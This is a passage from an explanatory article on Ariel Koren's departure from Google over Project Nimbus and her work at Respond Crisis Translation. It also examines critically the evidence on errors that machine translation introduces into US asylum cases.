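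Ini has a good point. The article included Koren's argument that the São Paulo staff were working from home but left out the date of Google's decision, which mattered far more. But it is unfair to say that the article "conceals evidence", since it twice reported that she had lost. Both critics also overstated the finding. Ini wrote that Google decided before Koren's activism, and Elder of Ziyon wrote that it decided before her complaints about Israel began, which would put the decision before May 2021. The blog also speculated, without evidence, that she had already found another job.

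Mondoweiss reported that Koren had complained to the NLRB but not that the agency had dismissed the complaint. The union's press release did not mention the labor case, although the union's parent organization had brought it.

### The resignation letter and the colleagues' testimonies

The Arab American News reported that Koren published her resignation letter on the blogging site Medium, under a title that began *Google's Complicity in Israeli Apartheid*. She wrote that "retaliation, a hostile environment, and illegal actions by the company" left her no choice but to leave. The NLRB had by then declined to pursue the allegation that Google broke the law over the move, so the phrase "illegal actions" reflected her own opinion of the law.

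Much of the letter concerned Jewglers and the treatment of pro-Palestinian staff. Koren said that she and 626 other employees had written to executives about the group's bias and received no response, while management met with its steering committee. Al Jazeera's *Google employee resigns saying company ‘silences Palestinians’* quotes a passage in which she added that retaliation had fallen disproportionately on women, queer employees and employees of color. Checking this would require Google's company-wide records of warnings and dismissals, which Koren did not have.

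In a more specific example from Koren, Google employees received an invitation to a virtual tour of Hebron, a Palestinian city in the West Bank where Israeli settlers also live. A Jewish employee asked pointedly whether the tour would discuss "ongoing war crimes" by the Israeli government. According to Koren, someone flagged the message for discrimination, harassment and bullying, although the question was about a government and not a colleague.

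The letter ended by asking readers to join No Tech for Apartheid, amplify Palestinian voices and press Google to drop Nimbus. That week the union held a press conference outside Google's San Francisco office, where Gabriel Schubiner accused the company of choosing "money over morality", according to Axios' *Group of Google workers wants an end to contract with Israeli government* (2022).

Jewish Diaspora in Tech released the fifteen colleagues' testimonies in a video. Several of the colleagues were Palestinians who stayed anonymous, so volunteers read their words. One colleague said Google had been a dream job until Nimbus, but now felt that the salary came from "the oppression of my family back home". Another reported seeing coworkers warned "just for having empathy for Palestinians". A third had shared a fundraiser in a company forum and was told that the phrase "Support Palestine" was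 offensive and antisemitic.

Koren told Democracy Now! that some people had also had their pay cut, but none of the six testimonies it broadcast mentions this. Activists collected the statements for a campaign, and they are hard to check because they are anonymous, so they cannot show how common such treatment was. Whatever the reason for the São Paulo order, the people who gave the statements had a plausible reason to hide their names, since they had just seen a colleague who spoke under her own name leave the company. Google did not respond when Computer Weekly asked whether it favored pro-Israel employees over their critics.

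## Crisis translation and Koren's criticism of machine translation

When Koren left Google in August 2022, she was already running Respond Crisis Translation, an organization founded in 2019 that helps people deal with courts, hospitals and schools in a language they do not speak. Through it she took up a second dispute with the technology industry, over the use of machine translation (software that translates without a human translator) in asylum cases.

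### A side project that Google praised

In 2018 Koren interpreted for asylum seekers at the US-Mexico border, where more than 7,000 people from Central America were arriving. She and Fernanda Montes de Oca, who worked for Google for Education in Mexico, then built a network of volunteer translators called Respond. Google praised the two on its blog during the COVID-19 pandemic, in a post titled *Meet the Googlers breaking down language barriers for migrants*. By then Respond was a registered NGO with about 1,400 volunteers, and it had handled about 1,600 cases and covered 53 languages. Koren warned in the post that "a typo or misspelled word" was often enough to disqualify an asylum case. She later based her criticism of translation software on that point, but the post does not mention software.

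The press usually describes Koren as Respond's sole founder. But Bloomberg Businessweek's *Decoding the Babel At the Border* (2023) says she developed the idea with a few other interpreters. Respond Crisis Translation's *Our Team* now lists her and Meg Sears as co-founders, and no longer names Montes de Oca among the staff. Bloomberg also writes that Koren quit Google to work at Respond full time, and does not mention Nimbus. That is compatible with her complaint of retaliation, but suggests she had other work to go to.

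Koren won two fellowships for this work in 2022. Ashoka elected her that year, and the Roddenberry Foundation lists her among its 2022 fellows.

### How Respond finds and pays translators

In the summer of 2023, Rosie Ibarra Lopez, who works for a legal-aid group in Arizona, met a Mauritanian man in immigration detention who spoke neither French nor Wolof. He turned out to speak Pulaar, a language of the Senegal river basin. Ibarra emailed Respond, where a worker in Berlin couldn't find a speaker in the network and passed the request to Doudou Koné, a high school English teacher in Senegal. Koné asked around on Facebook and WhatsApp and found a speaker in northern Senegal, who interpreted for the man at Ibarra's next visit.

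The number of languages Respond advertises partly reflects how well it can find translators. Ashoka reported 108 languages and more than 2,500 translators and interpreters in 2022. In December 2023, Bloomberg reported more than 170 languages, again with more than 2,500 translators and interpreters, in 87 countries. Respond claimed more than 180 languages on its home page in 2025.

Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported that the collective had translated more than 13,000 asylum applications by September 2023. That figure probably includes other kinds of work. *Respond Crisis Translation*, a Rights CoLab profile from 2022 or later, gives a total of 7,900 cases of all kinds since the founding, and Bloomberg reported a little over 5,000 cases for 2023, including school report cards and therapy sessions. Together, these add up to about 13,000.

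Respond's services are free for individuals, and organizations pay on a sliding scale. Respond charges for some requests, such as those in Indigenous and African languages, so that it can pay translators who are refugees, deportees or short of money. Its funding came at first from friends and family, then from a crowdfunding campaign in late 2020 that raised about $20,000, and later from partner organizations and two grants worth $225,000.

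In 2021 Respond paid 30% of its translators, and it planned to pay 50% the next year. Ashoka says that more than 400 people were earning "a full livelihood" through this work. That is hard to believe, because Respond's projected budget for 2022 was $550,000, or $1,375 a person even if it had no other costs. Most of the 400 must have had other income, unless partner organizations were paying them much larger sums directly.

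### Respond's work in 2025 and 2026

Koren is still executive director, according to Respond's team page. The board includes Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna, two AI researchers who also left Google after disputes with the company.

Respond Crisis Translation's Arabic team alone covered 1,684 cases in 2025, according to the organization's *Appreciation to all the Arabic team*. Its July 2026 letter *Dear RCT community* reported that it had more than 700 partner organizations, whose fees had historically provided about 60% of its revenue. Many of those partners had lost federal grants, so Respond was doing more work for free. Detention and deportation cases had increased sharply. Its interpreters had also helped Colombian migrants whom the United States had deported to the Democratic Republic of Congo.

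Some of Respond's work relates to the cause over which Koren left Google. More than 90 of its linguists translated training materials and interpreted for the Global Sumud Flotilla, which tried to break the blockade of Gaza in spring 2026. In January, Respond had started a semester-long course for students in Gaza who want to become professional translators, with stipends for computers and internet access. More recently, its teams translated the website of ICE Watch Legal into Hmong, Somali and Spanish, according to Respond's *RCT News*.

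### "Language violence" and "language justice"

Respond describes most of this work in two terms of its own, language violence and language justice. Ashoka's profile defines language violence as denying people good translation and interpretation while they navigate "critical systems" such as immigration, medicine and schools. Language justice is the remedy, in which institutions treat translation as something they owe people and pay translators properly. Koren's group insists on proper pay because it thinks low wages cause the shortage of interpreters. In its view, plenty of people speak the languages, but few of them can afford to train or to work for nothing.

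The profile also defines language violence more narrowly, as "the systemic wielding of language deprivation to cause harm". A hospital that has no budget for a Pulaar interpreter commits language violence under the first definition but not the second. Respond has good evidence of neglect but weaker evidence of intent. Ashoka's main example of intent is its claim that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) routinely rejects asylum claims over a single misspelled word, but ICE does not decide asylum claims. Asylum officers at another agency and immigration judges do, although ICE's lawyers argue against applicants in court.

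### The argument about asylum papers

Koren's case against machine translation starts from the US government's rule that asylum materials must be in English. The government does not pay for translation, so people who may have fled with very little have to produce hundreds of pages in a language they often cannot read. Many must also bring their own interpreter to the asylum interview, a requirement Koren criticized on public radio, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *Respond Blog*.

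Small errors can sink an asylum claim. Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, a judge may find an applicant not credible because of any inconsistency, whether or not it goes to the heart of the claim. "The application needs to be absolutely perfect," Koren told The Guardian, in a remark that Futurism repeated. She exaggerates, since judges have to weigh all the circumstances and applicants can explain a discrepancy.

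Translation software introduces such inconsistencies, most often in languages with little digital text to train on. An applicant who reads no English cannot catch them. Koren does not want to ban the software, but she concludes that a qualified person has to check the result. In Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), she said that "it can be your friend that you use as a helper", but that anyone who relies on it alone will fail the applicant. The Refugee Translation Project, a New York group that does similar work, refuses to use machine translation at all.

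### The reported errors

In the clearest example, from 2020, a US court denied a woman's claim because her written statement did not match her interviews. The woman, who spoke Pashto, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, had said in the interviews that she went through a certain event alone, but the statement seemed to place other people there with her. Uma Mirkhail, a translator at Respond, later reviewed the papers and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". The case supports each step of Koren's argument, since the document was in English, the error was tiny, the language had little training data, and nobody checked the translation.

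Koren told Context that Respond had "countless" cases of names translated as months of the year, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns. Context does not say which languages were involved, but the first error could easily happen in Spanish, where Julio is both a man's name and July. A wrong time frame may be the most damaging of these errors, because an officer can compare it with the dates given at an interview. In another case, a woman described her abusive father as "mi jefe", which some Spanish speakers use for a father. The app translated it as "my boss", and her application failed.

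In another case, a translation app kept breaking down while lawyers were using it to take a woman's account of domestic abuse. They ran out of time before they heard a crucial detail, which damaged the claim. A better translation model would not necessarily have helped them.

Carlos, a Brazilian who cannot read or write, filled out his asylum papers in a California detention center by speaking into a tablet with a translation app. The papers that reached the court had the wrong city and state and some reversed sentences. Samara Zuza, the Respond translator who later worked with him, thinks these errors caused the rejection of his first attempts to get released. She was referring to his detention, not the asylum claim itself.

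Nearly all of this evidence comes from Respond, which sees the cases that go wrong and earns money from human translation. The one statistic is weak. Koren told Context that a colleague had estimated that machine translation caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. Five months earlier, Muhammed Yaseen of Respond's Afghan team had told Rest of World that he expected at least 40% of asylum decisions to be incorrect "if we rely on machines". If Yaseen was the colleague, as seems likely, Koren had turned his prediction into a claim about past cases.

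The examples are also weaker evidence about the government than some headlines suggested, because in most of them the applicant or the lawyers seem to have used the software. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a think tank, told Context that it was unclear how much the immigration system itself relied on such tools. Google replied that it tests each of the 133 languages it then supported to "a high standard for translation quality" and offers the service free.

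### What newer tests found

AI models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a current one that reads a whole statement would probably work out from context that "mi jefe" referred to a father. But translation quality still varies between languages. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, had people rate translations from English into two West African languages on a five-point scale. The models scored 4.0 to 4.5 in Hausa but 1.0 to 2.2 in Fongbe, and the best model for one language was not the best for the other. A good result in one African language is therefore little reason to trust the software in another.

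In Belgium, researchers tried out a tool for sending notices to asylum seekers in seven reception centers. De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues (2026) found in *MaTIAS* that translation quality differed considerably between languages, and that the Tigrinya translations, which many Eritrean refugees would need, were too poor to use.

For the languages in Respond's best-known cases, the evidence is less direct. According to *PashtoCorp* (Rahman, 2026), Pashto has about 60 million speakers but remains "severely underrepresented" in language technology. Rahman assembled a collection of 1.25 billion words, 83 times larger than the previous largest one made for the language. Gemma-3n, a small Google model, answered 64.6% of questions correctly on a Pashto reading test. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) reports that most of the small and medium-sized open models tested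 could not write more than a few coherent sentences in Haitian Creole.

Dari and Tajik are both varieties of Persian. *Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a test by Arnob and Mahi in which almost all the open models scored only about 1 on Tajik, on a 100-point scale of overlap with a human translation. But Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet, while Dari shares its script with the Persian of Iran, so the models may do much better on Dari.

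In 2025 Respond also ran a test with the research group Taraaz, in which eight Respond linguists made 655 evaluations of answers from three AI models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. The questions were ones refugees might ask, such as how asylum procedure works or how to arrange a child's schooling. According to Respond's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, the answers were consistently worse than in English, and the gap was widest in Kurdish and Pashto. An AI judge that graded the same answers found 159 problems of tone and empathy, while the linguists found 241, and it never answered "unsure". This is some evidence against letting software do the checking, but the test measured advice from chatbots, not the translation of documents.

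These studies have two weaknesses as evidence for Koren's criticism. Most used small or older models, well behind the best of late 2026. Most also tested translation into the language that models handle less well, whereas asylum papers are translated into English, which models generally handle better. None measured how often a leading model or a human translator makes a material error in translating a Pashto or Dari asylum statement.

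One case study does examine translation into English. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe visiting an American emergency call center in September 2025 to try a service that translates text messages to 911. The service advertised 55 languages, but its Arabic translation was built for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. No human translator checked the output, and the service did not tell callers that a machine was translating. Asylum statements have a similar problem because applicants write as they speak. Yaseen complained in 2023 that the tools failed on words for relatives in Dari dialects and on military ranks, which matter greatly to a former soldier's claim.

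On this evidence, Koren is right that the risk is highest in poorly resourced languages, but how high it is with the best current software is unknown. Her conclusion is better supported than her examples, because even a rare error can do serious harm when the person it affects cannot detect it.

### US government practice

Federal policy has moved away from Koren's position since 2025. President Trump declared English the official language of the United States that March, and in July the Justice Department, which also runs the immigration courts, issued a memo telling agencies to cut "non-essential" services in other languages. It encouraged them to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" for communicating with people who speak limited English, according to Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’*. The memo gave little detail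 on how to manage the risks. Yet beSpacific's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* quotes the government's own web guidance as stating that "all translations should be checked by a competent human translator", which is nearly the same as Koren's conclusion.

ICE began using a real-time translation tool built with Microsoft Azure in June 2025, according to a government inventory reported by FedScoop. During the tool's development, the Department of Homeland Security said that staff would not rely on it alone for materials "vital to an individual's rights or benefits". Just Security doubted this and expected agents to use the tool to explain rights and pass on deadlines. Migrants who miss those deadlines can lose their claims. Translation errors in these conversations would be harder to find than the one in the Pashto statement, because a spoken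 exchange may leave no text for a translator to check later.

Nobody seems to know how many asylum cases machine translation has harmed. Respond was still collecting stories in July 2026 through a survey with researchers in Frankfurt.

### The case for software

The best argument for machine translation is that there are too few interpreters. In a 2022 memo, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which conducts asylum interviews, conceded that it might not have interpreters "readily available" for less common languages and told staff to put such cases on hold. People without an interpreter often rely on an overworked caseworker or their own children. Interviewing someone in the wrong language can be as harmful as using a bad translation app. Bloomberg describes a speaker of Chuj, a Mayan language, who had her first interview in Spanish. The United States deported her, and she spent eight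 years on an appeal, which she won partly because of errors in that interview.

Tarjimly, a nonprofit backed by Google, tries to reduce the shortage with volunteers and software. Since 2017 its app has connected refugees with people who speak their language, and requests for Afghan languages rose fourfold in 2022. A feature called FirstPass gives a volunteer an AI draft to correct. These corrections also help train outside AI models, according to The Star's *A volunteer network of interpreters wants to make refugees' languages more accessible*. *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context* (Moerman, Tezcan and Macken, 2026) provides some support for this approach. It found that showing AI models similar sentences from a store of only 358 existing translations improved the output, most of all in languages with little training data.

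Tarjimly and Koren both support human review of machine translations, but they differ in how strictly they require it. Tarjimly's chief operating officer, Sara Haj-Hassan, told Rest of World that trusting machine translations without human review "would be irresponsible". Tarjimly's staff explained in Global Voices' *Language should never stand in the way of care, dignity or justice* (2025) that a volunteer who tries to submit an unedited FirstPass draft gets a prompt to reflect. The volunteer can apparently still send it.

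Court and colleagues object that people defend machine translation by comparing it with no service at all, when the law often entitles the public to a qualified interpreter. This objection is fair for a 911 center but weaker for asylum papers, because the government doesn't owe applicants a translation of their own evidence. An applicant with a filing deadline and no money may have no other way to get one. In that case, a corrected machine draft would be a clear gain, and Koren's term "helper" is consistent with that use.

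But correcting a draft still takes someone who knows both languages. Software can save Spanish or Hausa translators a lot of time. It helps much less with Fongbe or Tigrinya, where the drafts are poor, and an organization may have no better option than to ask around until it finds a speaker, as Koné did.
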